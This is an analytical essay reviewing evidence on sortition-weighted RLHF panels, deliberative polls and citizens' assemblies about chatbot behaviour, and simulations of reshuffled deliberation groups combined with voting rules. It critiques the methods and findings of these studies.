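To test the models, the team used a 75-clause constitution that an earlier project had written using input from about 1,000 US adults. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in total. It then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, by how well they followed the clause. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The last column shows how many of the other four models each one beat on average.

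| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, Hard Panel beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time and the one trained on the US sample 57.6% of the time. Soft Panel beat the full-data model only 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for the two smaller models, and Soft Panel's lead over the full-data model grew with model size.

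### Did representativeness produce the gain?

Most of Hard Panel's lead seems to have come from something other than demographic balance, so it doesn't show that 145 well-chosen raters are better than 1,394 badly chosen ones. Soft Panel applies the same demographic correction that Hard Panel applies on average, and it gained only 2 points over an even split. This equivalence holds only for the loss, so the finished models could still differ.

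One possible explanation for the result is who happened to be on the panel. The team drew a single panel of 145 people, and another draw might have included quite different people. The 95% confidence interval for the 61.8% figure (60.2% to 63.4%) reflects variation in the rankings, not variation between possible panels.

The models also differed in dataset size, which may have affected the ranking. All of them received the same number of training updates, so the full-data model was trained on each pair about twice, and Hard Panel on each of its pairs about 20 times. Both models trained on small datasets beat both trained on large ones, as one would expect if repetition helped. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining the two small-dataset models with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as those of the large-dataset models. The ranking held and the gaps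 shrank, but Hard Panel was still trained on each pair about 12 times. A better control would be one model, or preferably several, each trained on data from 145 PRISM raters drawn at random without quotas.

The raters' locations make the demographic explanation harder to believe. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, with 27 in the UK and 62 elsewhere. Yet the panel beat an all-US sample on a test that Americans had written. Perhaps the panel's quotas on religion, education and other traits made up for its members' locations, or perhaps the test mostly measures general answer quality, on which Americans have no special authority.

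Sana and colleagues suggest that the LEXIMIN selection algorithm may have helped by protecting people with rare combinations of traits from near-zero chances of selection. This doesn't fit Flanigan and colleagues' findings very well, since the volunteers nearly excluded by the older algorithm had common traits. LEXIMIN also protects only people's chances of being selected, and a model trained on a single panel is trained only on the judgements of those who were.

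Soft Panel's small gain is the cleaner evidence for demographic correction, but giving raters equal influence may also have contributed to it. In both panel methods, the team weighted raters equally before applying any demographic weights, regardless of how many pairs each had supplied. They describe the full-data model as unweighted, so raters who supplied more pairs may have had more influence on it.

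Another weakness is that GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its five rankings for each question agreed well, and answer length had little effect, with the longer answer winning only 53.7% of comparisons. But consistent rankings can still be wrong about which answers the American public would prefer, and the study did not ask people to check them.

The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, is retitled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Its abstract gives no win rates but reports that Hard Panel still ranks highest on PRISM and that Soft Panel still beats the full data. The new version also tests other panel sizes, other weightings and a second dataset, and its abstract calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". Soft Panel becomes more competitive when selecting a panel would discard a lot of better data. The original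 main result therefore looks less general, and I trust the revised conclusion more.

The PRISM raters also worked alone, without hearing each other's reasons. The study is therefore evidence about recruitment, and it does not show whether 145 people would have produced a better model if they had talked to each other first.

### Online panels and the limits of 145 people

The Hard Panel lottery covered only the last step of sortition. It drew from crowdworkers who had already signed up for online tasks, not from people invited at random from the American public. Raters are usually recruited this way, and it is much quicker than posting 20,000 letters, but it adds another layer of self-selection. Weighting by 1/q assumes that the organisers invited people at random, and nobody knows how likely a given member of the public was to be on the crowdwork platform. Quotas can give such a panel the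 right mix of ages and ethnicities, but it will still lack the views of people who would never join the platform.

For ordinary comparisons, the developer can correct some of the imbalance afterwards by weighting, as Soft Panel does. That is much harder after a discussion, because counting one person's answer 17 times doesn't add what 16 other people would have said. A deliberative format therefore needs the right mix of participants from the start, before anyone divides them into groups.

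A panel of 100 to 150 people is large enough to match the population on a few traits and to show a clear majority. With 145 randomly chosen people, the margin of error when opinion is evenly split is about 8 percentage points either way. That is small enough to tell a 70–30 split from an even one, but too large to do the same for a 54–46 split. Self-selection adds error that this margin doesn't include.

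Such a panel represents small groups less well. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about seven members, enough to raise a concern that others had missed but far too few to show how opinion divides within the group. A group that makes up 1% would have no members in nearly a quarter of random draws. Combinations of traits are even harder to cover. If each of the seven traits in the Hard Panel quotas had only two categories, there would be 128 possible combinations, with roughly one person for each.

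These gaps matter most on contested questions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulated juries of PRISM raters and found, in a preliminary analysis, that a jury's composition and voting rule could change the outcome substantially, particularly when jurors' preferences varied a lot. If a developer needs to know how recent immigrants would react to the immigration answer, it should recruit them at a higher rate than their share of the population and keep their judgements separate. It can then weight those judgements to match that share when it estimates what the whole public thinks.

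## What do deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies do to people's judgements?

Once a developer has its 100 raters, it can record their judgements straight away or let them deliberate first. Deliberation takes at least a weekend of everyone's time, so the developer will want to know how much it changes people's judgements and whether it improves them. Most of the evidence here comes from deliberative polls, several of which asked the public how chatbots and other AI products should behave. Citizens' assemblies are similar in most respects but end very differently.

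### How each format works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx describe a procedure with roughly these steps:

1. The organisers survey a representative sample about a set of proposals.
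2. They give participants briefing materials that outsiders have checked for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts.
4. Experts who disagree with each other answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants answer the same survey again, each on their own.

Suppose the 100 raters attend such a poll, and one proposal is that the assistant should give its own opinion on immigration policy. One rater might score the proposal 8 out of 10 before the event and 5 afterwards. Nobody asks the groups to reach agreement, and the other participants don't have to know that this rater's score changed.

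A citizens' assembly also starts with a lottery, followed by a long period of learning and discussion. Its members then write joint recommendations for policymakers, as Kyi and colleagues explain, citing Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion. An assembly typically meets on several weekends over a few months, because its members have to study the issue and also draft, amend and vote on a text. At the end of an assembly, the 100 raters might vote 70–30 to recommend that the assistant present the main views on immigration and give a verdict only if the user asks for one.

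### Which format suits training data?

Deliberative polls suit comparisons and ratings better than citizens' assemblies do because they give the developer a separate record for each person, including dissenters. The developer can also compare each person's final answer with their first. An assembly mainly produces a joint text, which may not record how many members voted against it.

The poll's weakness is that participants choose among a restricted set of options that someone else has defined, although most policy problems are open-ended (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*). If a survey asks how an assistant should respond and offers only a verdict, a balanced answer and a refusal, the developer won't learn that many people wanted the assistant to ask the user which of these they would like. The members of an assembly could have written that down, so an assembly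 is the more natural format for drafting a constitution, where most of the work is choosing the wording.

A developer could also combine the two formats by having a small assembly draft principles and participants in a larger deliberative poll rate them. Poll participants could compare pairs of actual AI answers, but people in the forums described below rated general statements, so the results resemble principles more than preference data.

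### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023 Meta ran a deliberative poll on how chatbots should engage with their users, together with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group. The event had 1,545 participants, and 1,108 people in the control group completed the second survey.

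Participants received written and video briefings with arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend they alternated between small-group video discussions and question sessions with experts. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had not spoken and intervening when someone was abusive. Each country's participants deliberated separately in their own language. The control group only answered the two surveys.

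Some opinions moved a long way between the surveys:

- Spanish support for human-like chatbots rose from 38% to 54%.
- The share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every response fell from 34% to 19%. More of them now preferred periodic reminders or a single notice at registration.
- American opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user rose from 36% to 52%.
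- American support for stopping a chatbot with an entertaining persona from answering questions outside that role rose from 43% to 58%.

In the shift on personas, opposition to the proposal fell by less than 3 points, while the share who answered "don't know" fell from 23.5% to 12.9%. Many participants seem to have formed an opinion during the event rather than been persuaded to change one. Before the weekend, nearly a quarter of the Americans might have had to guess in an ordinary comparison, which has no "don't know" option.

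### Comparing participants with controls

People can also change their answers because of the news, or simply because they are answering the same questions a second time. Chang and colleagues therefore subtract the change in the control group from the change among participants:

$$\text{effect} = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

P and C are the average ratings of participants and controls, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The American participants' average support for using past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The average for the controls, who had no briefing or discussion, also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77. The forum's effect is the difference between these two changes, about −0.6, so more than a third of the participants' change would probably have happened without the forum.

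The table gives this effect for six of the proposals. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use them if the user knows and can see and delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Take information mainly from organisations in the user's country | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
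| Be as human-like as possible, if the user knows | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Be able to give answers some find offensive, if the user knows | −0.65* | −0.15 | −0.23 | +0.33 |
| Keep a chatbot with an entertaining persona to that role | +0.13 | 0.00 | +0.46* | +0.28 |

The clearest pattern is that, in all four countries, the forum made people less willing to let a chatbot use their conversations secretly and more willing to allow it if they were told and had control. The other shifts varied by country. American support for confining a persona to its role rose 15 points, but this no longer stands out because the control group moved in the same direction.

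Across the 36 proposals in this comparison, Chang and colleagues found significant effects on 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. That is 30 out of 144 tests, when chance alone would produce about seven. The forum changed opinions on some proposals but had no detectable effect on most. The study may have missed smaller effects, since a difference of 0.44 points was not significant in the American sample.

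Chang and colleagues argue that an unchanged opinion is still a considered judgement, because the person has kept it after hearing the case against it. This is fair, and a developer may well value the reassurance. But a developer who only needs the average rating could have got much the same answer on most of these proposals from an ordinary survey, for far less money.

None of the proposals addressed whether a chatbot should give a verdict on a political question. Perhaps the closest proposal was that a chatbot should explain a topic's trade-offs by drawing on organisations in the user's country, unless their views conflict with human rights. American support for this rose from 51% to 62%, but the effect relative to the controls was not statistically significant.

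The control group is also somewhat less comparable to the forum group than it would be in a clinical trial. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested, but only 39% of those invited to the forum attended, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. Attendees, who gave up a weekend, may therefore differ from controls, who only filled in a survey. In Germany the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Subtracting the controls' change corrects for these different starting points, but not for any difference in how ready people are to change their minds.

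The largest German effect was on ratings of the use of national sources, which participants rated about 1 point higher relative to controls. More than half of that gap arose because the controls' average fell by 0.53. The forum cannot explain that fall, because the controls did not attend it.

### Forums on agents, glasses and AI law

Meta held another forum in 2024, on AI agents, in Nigeria, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India and South Africa. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compares this forum with the 2023 forum and a later American one on the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. During the 2024 forum, this share rose from 77% to 89% in Nigeria and from 76% to 88% in Turkey, but only from 63% to 64% in South Africa. It rose by 1 to 12 points in all ten national samples across the three forums.

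Since an AI company organised these events, a sceptic might suspect that the briefings were biased towards its product. But in the 2023 forum, the share of Americans who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, so some people evidently tried one after hearing about the event, and their views may have changed because they liked it. The figures for AI's impact also don't subtract any change among controls. Still, a developer that organises its own deliberation should expect this suspicion and should at least publish the briefing.

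The American forum, held in November 2025, discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. It had 319 participants, and a control group again took only the surveys. Among the proposals about who should decide how people use the glasses, letting workplaces and schools set their own rules gained the most support, rising from 63% to 80%. Opposition to glasses that always monitor their surroundings and automatically decide when to record rose from 55% to 73%, while support barely changed, from 18% to 16%. As with the chatbot personas, the extra opponents seem to have come mainly from people who had been undecided or in the middle. These figures are changes among participants only, not compared with the control group, so they may overstate the forum's effect.

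The lab also ran a forum on AI agents in November 2025 for a group of companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants came from India and the United States. Academics and organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials, and some of them also served on the expert panels. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, although they became more open to these if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than inferring it from their location or language. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures, so it is hard to judge how much of this came from deliberation.

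A month earlier, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab had polled 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado about that state's AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67 (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The law covers algorithms that help make decisions about things like jobs and housing, and the topics included developers' legal responsibilities, so the poll is more relevant to regulation than to how a chatbot should answer. The Colorado sample is also small. Even if it were perfectly random, it would have a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points either way on an evenly divided question.

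The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has announced a 2026 industry forum with more companies and a wider agenda, but no results from it seem to have appeared by early October 2026. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the lab's page for a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 industry forum.

### Is it the reading or the talking?

A deliberative poll changes several things at once. Participants in the 2023 forum read a briefing, watched videos, talked to strangers and questioned experts, and some tried a chatbot. The controls did none of this as part of the study, so comparing the two groups can't show which part mattered. The answer matters a lot for cost because, if reading accounts for most of the effect, a developer can send the same briefing to thousands of raters who work alone, without bringing them together for a weekend.

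Some evidence suggests that participants learned from the materials. The share of correct answers to a question about what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to state something false as if it were true) rose from 34% to 50% in the United States and from 40% to 60% in Germany, but by only 7 percentage points in Brazil. The briefing contained the answers to all the knowledge questions. However, someone who skipped it could have learned the same facts in the discussion, so the gains can't be attributed to reading alone.

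In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) separated the effect of a deliberative poll's sessions from the effect of reading beforehand. Their poll in New Haven, Connecticut, covered the expansion of a regional airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed revenue sharing first. Everyone answered a survey at the halfway point, when they had had the chance to read about both issues but had discussed only one. The difference between the halves therefore measures the effect of the sessions alone. The sessions had a much larger effect on views about revenue sharing than on views about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue.

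The design still doesn't separate the effect of small-group discussion from that of the expert sessions, but any developer could copy it by adding one survey. For example, 50 of the 100 raters could discuss the immigration answer on Saturday while the other 50 discuss privacy. The developer would survey everyone that evening and swap the topics on Sunday. If immigration is like the airport, most people will have heard the arguments already and discussion will change little. Discussion may change judgements more on obscure questions about how a chatbot handles data, which would fit the consistent effects on consent in Meta's forum.

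More recently, Hewitt and colleagues studied whether AI models influence people in the way that deliberation does. They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum, and had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six AI models. Some discussed a set of the proposals, for ten minutes on average, while a control group discussed travel. The proposals that gained support in the policy chats tended to be those that had gained support in the polls. The travel chats showed no such pattern.

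This suggests one can reproduce part of a deliberative poll's effect, or at least its general direction, without a group. People may be responding to the same arguments whether they hear them from a neighbour, an expert or a chatbot. But an association across proposals doesn't mean the shifts were equally large, and the chats and polls had different participants. A chat also differs from reading a briefing, since the model replies.

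In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the 10-point scale, but in the chats it did not narrow. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models' answers matched what people wanted to hear more often than a political opponent's would have, although they didn't test this. If they are right, facts and arguments alone can move the average opinion, but bringing opposing camps closer together requires other people.

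None of the forums has run anything close to the experiment that would be most useful for model training. It would randomly assign raters to three groups, all judging the same pairs of answers. One group would judge straight away, one would read the briefing first, and one would read the briefing and then talk together before judging.

### Can discussion distort people's judgements?

Critics of deliberation worry that people change their minds for bad reasons. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, test for three such effects:

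- homogenisation: opinions within a group become more alike
- polarisation: the group's average moves further towards the extreme it already leaned to
- domination: the average moves towards the views of socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education

Suppose five of the raters form a group and score the proposal for a verdict on immigration at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, an average of 6. After the discussion, their scores are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, an average of 7. The group has homogenised, because the scores are closer together. It has also polarised, because its average has moved from 1 point above the middle of the scale to 2 points above. If the two people who started at 8 and 10 are the only graduates, the change also looks like domination, because the group's average has moved towards theirs.

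All of this could have happened because the graduates talked over everyone else, or because somebody made a good argument for giving a verdict. The scores would be the same either way, so we can't tell from a single group which explanation is right. If these patterns appeared routinely across many groups and topics, good arguments would be a less plausible explanation, because there is no reason for the better argument always to favour the side that is already ahead or the side with more degrees.

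Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of small group and issue from 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or routine distortion of any of the three kinds. Opinions became very slightly more alike, and groups were slightly more likely to moderate than to polarise. Fishkin, a co-author, invented the format and has a stake in its reputation, so independent replication would be welcome. However, the number of groups makes a chance result unlikely.

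**Homogenisation.** In the American polls in Hewitt and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13 points on the 10-point scale. This is a small drop, but it is measured across the whole sample, which can remain diverse even if each small group converges on its own view. In Meta's forum, participants still disagreed considerably after the weekend. Americans under 45 had been 20 to 40 points more favourable than older people to letting users have romantic relationships with chatbots and to similar proposals, and these gaps shrank only a little.

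The best-known evidence that deliberation can reduce polarisation comes from *America in One Room*, a deliberative poll that brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. They discussed five national issues, including immigration, and a control group answered the same questions. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and disliked each other less afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues include nine of the poll's proposals, on taxes and benefits, in the figures above, but caution that such results apply more to complex policies than to issues that have become symbols of identity.

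The make-up of the groups probably explains much of this. People are more likely to polarise when they talk only to those who agree with them, and random assignment makes such groups rare. If opinion is split 60–40, a random group of ten will be entirely on one side less than 1% of the time.

**Domination** is a harder objection to answer. Karpowitz and Mendelberg ran experiments on groups of five, varying the number of women and the voting rule. Women in the minority spoke much less than their share of the time when the group decided by majority vote. The gap closed when the group had to decide unanimously, presumably because the men then needed the women's agreement. This is a particular worry for citizens' assemblies, which usually vote by majority. In a deliberative poll, the group makes no decision, and each person can ignore the loudest speaker when filling in the survey.

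The software in Meta's forums was also designed to give people equal opportunities to speak, but speaking time isn't the same as influence. Opinions didn't drift consistently towards men's views. In Spain, women moved towards men on whether informed users should be able to have romantic relationships with chatbots, and the gap narrowed from 19 points to 12. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on human-like chatbots doubled from 7 points to 14. In Germany, a gap of about 20 points on offensive answers hardly changed. These comparisons of averages can't show who led the discussions. To find out, an organiser could record speaking time by gender and education, then check whether people moved towards the views of whoever had talked most in their group.

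### Whose judgement is it afterwards?

Revel and Pénigaud call the argument for deliberative polls "fundamentally counterfactual", because the result is what a hypothetical, better-informed public would want. This objection would apply even if the discussion distorted nobody's judgement.

One reply is that the considered judgement is the more authentic of the two. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) borrows from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a person's will is the last preference they form in deliberation before they act. On this view, the 5 expresses what the rater who moved from 8 to 5 really wants, and the 8 was only a step towards it. This is a good reason to count that rater's final answer, but a much weaker reason to apply it to people who did not take part, because their last preference was formed without the briefing. The paper defines the will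 of humanity as the combined wills of all individuals, so by its own definition the participants' answers leave out most of that will.

Revel and Pénigaud instead think that a collective will doesn't exist apart from the procedures people use to represent it. An ordinary survey is also an artefact, because it makes people answer questions they may never have considered, in words somebody else chose. The developer is then choosing between two constructions of public opinion, and can reasonably prefer the better-informed one. This argument is persuasive for questions on which a quarter of people start out with no opinion, but less so where people have a settled view, because a survey then measures an opinion that already existed.

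Revel and Pénigaud's answer also comes with the condition that people treat such results as compasses that show possible directions, and they warn against using AI-generated summaries of public opinion to make binding decisions. Training a model on considered judgements can come uncomfortably close to making a binding decision, because every user gets the resulting answers whether they agree or not. A written specification that the company can revise and outsiders can criticise meets this condition better than a reward model does.

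Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberative polls on the grounds that people who disagree about an issue such as immigration can still agree that balanced information, discussion with opponents and questions to competing experts are a fair way to form a view. They concede that the people who select the information are never entirely neutral, and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. A company with users in Riyadh and Lagos can't assume that everyone finds the procedure equally fair.

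Considered judgements also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their comparison because the relevant facts had changed in the few years since the last poll. Views of AI may change even faster. After the 2023 forum, 54% of the American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, but before the 2025 forum, 38% of a new American sample thought so. That drop is larger than the change either forum produced, though differences between the samples may account for part of it.

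## Do several rounds in reshuffled groups beat a single round?

A developer that brings 100 raters together for a weekend will probably seat them at tables of about ten, and must decide who sits together and whether people change tables between sessions. The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, for example, spread its 104 members over 12 tables in each of 16 sessions and mixed them by age, gender and political affiliation.

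The most detailed comparison of such arrangements is the simulation by Mehra and colleagues. Five rounds in reshuffled groups did better than one round on most of their measures. But no people took part, and the reshuffled agents also had more rounds of discussion, so it's unclear whether changing groups helped.

### The simulated voters

Each run has 100 agents, 80 in a majority camp and 20 in a minority camp, who choose 5 winners from 50 candidates. In our example, the candidates would be draft principles for the assistant. Each agent is little more than a list of 50 utilities between 0 and 1, one for each candidate.

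The team draws a random ranking of the candidates for each camp, so the two camps' rankings are unrelated. Each agent gets a slightly altered copy of its camp's ranking. The probability of a particular copy is proportional to $0.2^d$, where d is the number of candidate pairs it orders differently from the camp's ranking. On average, d is about 12 out of 1,225 pairs, so each camp starts out almost unanimous. Each agent approves roughly its top ten candidates.

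Mehra and colleagues wanted cases where satisfying the most voters conflicts with covering everyone, so they kept only starting ballots on which approval voting (AV) had a representation ratio below 0.9 and Chamberlin–Courant (CC) had a utilitarian ratio below 0.9. Two random top-ten lists from 50 candidates share two candidates on average, and AV would normally elect a shared candidate, which covers both camps. The filter therefore probably discards most random draws and leaves populations with unusually little common ground. Mehra and colleagues averaged their results over 10,000 simulation runs.

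### How the agents change their minds

The agents follow a version of the bounded-confidence model, a standard model of how opinions spread. One agent in a group reports its utilities, and each listener moves part of the way towards them, but only on candidates where the two are already fairly close:

$$u_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases}(1-w)\,u_{\text{listener}} + w\,u_{\text{speaker}} & \text{if } |u_{\text{listener}} - u_{\text{speaker}}| \le \Delta \\ u_{\text{listener}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

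Here w is the weight the listener gives the speaker, and Δ is the largest gap the listener tolerates. Suppose a listener rates a principle at 0.4 and hears a speaker rate it at 0.7. With a weight of 0.5 and a tolerance of at least 0.3, the listener's rating moves to 0.55. With a tolerance of 0.2, the rating stays at 0.4. The rule applies to each candidate separately, so a listener can follow a speaker on one principle and ignore the same speaker on the next.

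Every agent has one weight for its own camp and an equal or smaller weight for the other camp. The team draws the weights and tolerances at random between 0 and 1. A round ends when everyone in the group has spoken once.

This kind of averaging can help a minority, but only with certain principles. Suppose all 100 agents keep talking until their views converge on the overall average.

| Principle | The 80 start at | The 20 start at | Average |
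|---|---|---|---|
| Say which claims are disputed | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Never give an opinion | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Always give a verdict | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The majority at first preferred "never give an opinion" to "say which claims are disputed", and averaging reverses that order. The minority gets a principle that it likes and that the majority already nearly liked, but it makes no progress on the one it wants most.

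### Six seating plans

Mehra and colleagues compared six ways of seating the agents. All but the last use ten groups of ten.

- **Like-minded:** eight groups contain only majority agents and two contain only minority agents.
- **Mixed:** each group has eight majority agents and two minority agents, like the population.
- **Random:** a lottery assigns agents to groups.
- **Reshuffled at random:** a new lottery assigns them in each round.
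- **Reshuffled by schedule:** a program looks for groupings in which few agents meet twice. It squares the number of times each pair has already met, adds up the squares, and tries to keep the total low. A pair that has met twice therefore counts as much as four pairs that have met once.
- **Whole population:** all 100 agents talk in one group. This would hardly work with people, and the team included it as an ideal benchmark.

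The two reshuffled plans run for five rounds, and the other four run for one. The mixed plan assumes the organisers know which camp each agent belongs to. A developer could learn this from the ballots raters cast on arrival.

### What reshuffling changed

The main score multiplies the utilitarian ratio by the representation ratio, so its maximum is 1. The table gives this score for AV and the average number of AV winners that had more support in the minority than in the majority on the first ballots (a fair share is one). The last column shows how often elections under CC satisfied extended justified representation (EJR).

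| Seating plan | Combined score, AV | Minority-supported winners, AV | EJR satisfied, CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 0.838 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Like-minded | 0.88 | 0.20 | 69.9% |
| Random | 0.952 | 0.30 | 81.9% |
| Mixed | 0.953 | 0.48 | 92.7% |
| Reshuffled at random | 0.984 | 0.65 | 31.4% |
| Reshuffled by schedule | 0.984 | 0.66 | 29.9% |
| Whole population | close to reshuffled | 0.92 | 6.1% |

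When groups mix the camps, most of the rise in the combined score comes from the first round. One round adds about 0.115, and switching to five reshuffled rounds adds only another 0.03. The number of minority-supported winners rises more evenly, but after five reshuffled rounds the minority still gets about two-thirds of its share.

Mixed groups elect noticeably more minority-supported candidates than random groups. Random assignment spreads the 20 minority agents unevenly, and on average about one random group in ten has none of them. The two kinds of group have almost identical combined scores, so a developer that looked only at those scores would see no reason to balance its groups.

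The scheduling program made no detectable difference compared with random reshuffling. Over five rounds, random reshuffling already introduces each agent to about 38 others, of the 45 possible with a perfect schedule. An organiser who wants to reshuffle people can therefore assign groups at random.

Reshuffling made the results under CC substantially worse. After five reshuffled rounds, about 80% of agents approve the most popular of the five winners. CC counts those agents as covered and fills the other seats with candidates who cover the remaining agents, so the least popular winner has less than 5% support. If the 80% agree on enough candidates, they have a claim to four winners but may get only one. CC showed the same weakness in the earlier 80/20 example, and it gets worse as agreement grows.

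With AV, the share of elections that satisfied EJR fell from 99.5% to 96.4% when groups were like-minded, but rose to 100% under every other plan. Mehra and colleagues think that each camp became more uniform by talking among itself, so the minority more often formed a cohesive group with a claim to a seat that it didn't win under AV. If so, the share could have fallen without the minority losing any seats, because its claim to one had become stronger.

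### Can discussion replace a proportional rule?

Mehra and colleagues conclude from these scores that simple voting rules with good deliberation can be as effective as complex ones. Proportional rules are harder to explain to voters than AV, and proportional approval voting (PAV) is also hard to compute. Without discussion, the method of equal shares (MES) has a combined score of 0.917 and PAV has 0.92. AV scores higher after a single round in mixed groups than either does without discussion, and about 7% higher after reshuffling.

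The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the 0.984 comes from ballots that discussion had already made more alike than before. A developer that has paid for the discussion can also apply PAV to the final ballots at almost no extra cost, and in the simulation, discussion also improved the scores of PAV and MES.

For a developer that cares about raters' first views, the evidence favours the proportional rule, PAV. AV needed five rounds of reshuffled discussion to elect 0.65 minority-supported candidates. PAV would probably elect about one from the first ballots, without any discussion, as in the earlier 80/20 example. The paper doesn't report that count for PAV, but it says that proportional rules already solve the problem.

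### More talk or new company?

An agent in a group of ten hears nine reports in a single round. Over five reshuffled rounds it hears 45, and in the whole-population group it hears 99. The plans that expose agents to more people therefore also give them more reports to respond to, and either difference could explain the better scores.

Keeping mixed groups together for five rounds would separate the effect of reshuffling from the effect of extra rounds, because members would still hear 45 reports, but all from the same nine agents. Mehra and colleagues didn't include this condition, and their appendices don't compare fixed groups with reshuffled ones over the same number of rounds.

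I suspect that the extra talk accounts for much of the gain. Each mixed group already mirrors the population, with eight agents from one camp and two from the other. If its members kept averaging until they agreed, every group would end up near the 0.79, 0.72 and 0.28 in the example above, and moving agents between groups would change little. The simulated groups would differ somewhat more, because tolerances vary and speaking order matters, and reshuffling would even out those differences. Mehra and colleagues link to their code, so someone could presumably test this by adding one condition.

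With real people, either design could plausibly do better. People who stay at the same table may come to trust each other enough to admit a doubt or an unpopular view. But a forceful speaker at a fixed table can influence the same nine people all weekend, and changing tables limits that. The simulation can't show either effect, because its agents don't remember who said what and each speaks exactly once per round.

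### How much follows from the assumptions?

Agreement is close to inevitable in this model. A listener who accepts a report always moves towards the speaker, so the range of opinions within a group can't widen. Listeners also accept reports readily. If two agents from different camps have unrelated views of a candidate, the gap between them averages a third of the scale, and a listener with a random tolerance will accept the report about two-thirds of the time. That rate seems far too high for people who disagree about immigration.

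Minority-supported candidates can also win without the minority persuading anyone. In the like-minded plan, majority agents never hear from the minority, yet AV elects an average of 0.20 such candidates. Twenty minority votes are far too few to elect anyone under AV, so majority agents must have moved those candidates up while talking among themselves. A candidate approved by half the majority and all of the minority counts as minority-supported, and a small reordering within the majority is enough to elect it. Some of the 0.48 for mixed groups and the 0.65 for reshuffled ones may also come from such shifts within the majority rather than from persuasion by the minority.

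The agents don't bring facts or reasons to the discussion, and they always report their utilities truthfully. With 10,000 runs, the differences between plans are unlikely to be due to chance, but they still depend on these simplifying assumptions.

*Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025), a master's thesis, tested a related model on data from 247 of the 523 participants in America in One Room. In this model, the DeGroot model, everyone repeatedly adopts a weighted average of the group's opinions, however far those opinions are from their own. The outcome was each participant's average position on 26 polarising questions.

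The model made opinions converge too strongly and removed extreme opinions that survived in the real event. It predicted the average opinions of participants sorted by their starting positions reasonably well, but only for the first three or four steps. For individuals, the starting position alone predicted the final one better than the model did after any number of steps. The model also predicted that liberal participants would change the most, but conservatives did.

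Bounded confidence should converge less than this, because listeners ignore views too far from their own. Sahrani also had to drop more than half of the participants for incomplete answers. Still, he tuned the model on the same data he tested it on, which should have improved its predictions. A step in his model is roughly comparable to a simulation round, and the prediction errors grew over later steps. If the same is true of bounded confidence, the five-round results are the least reliable.

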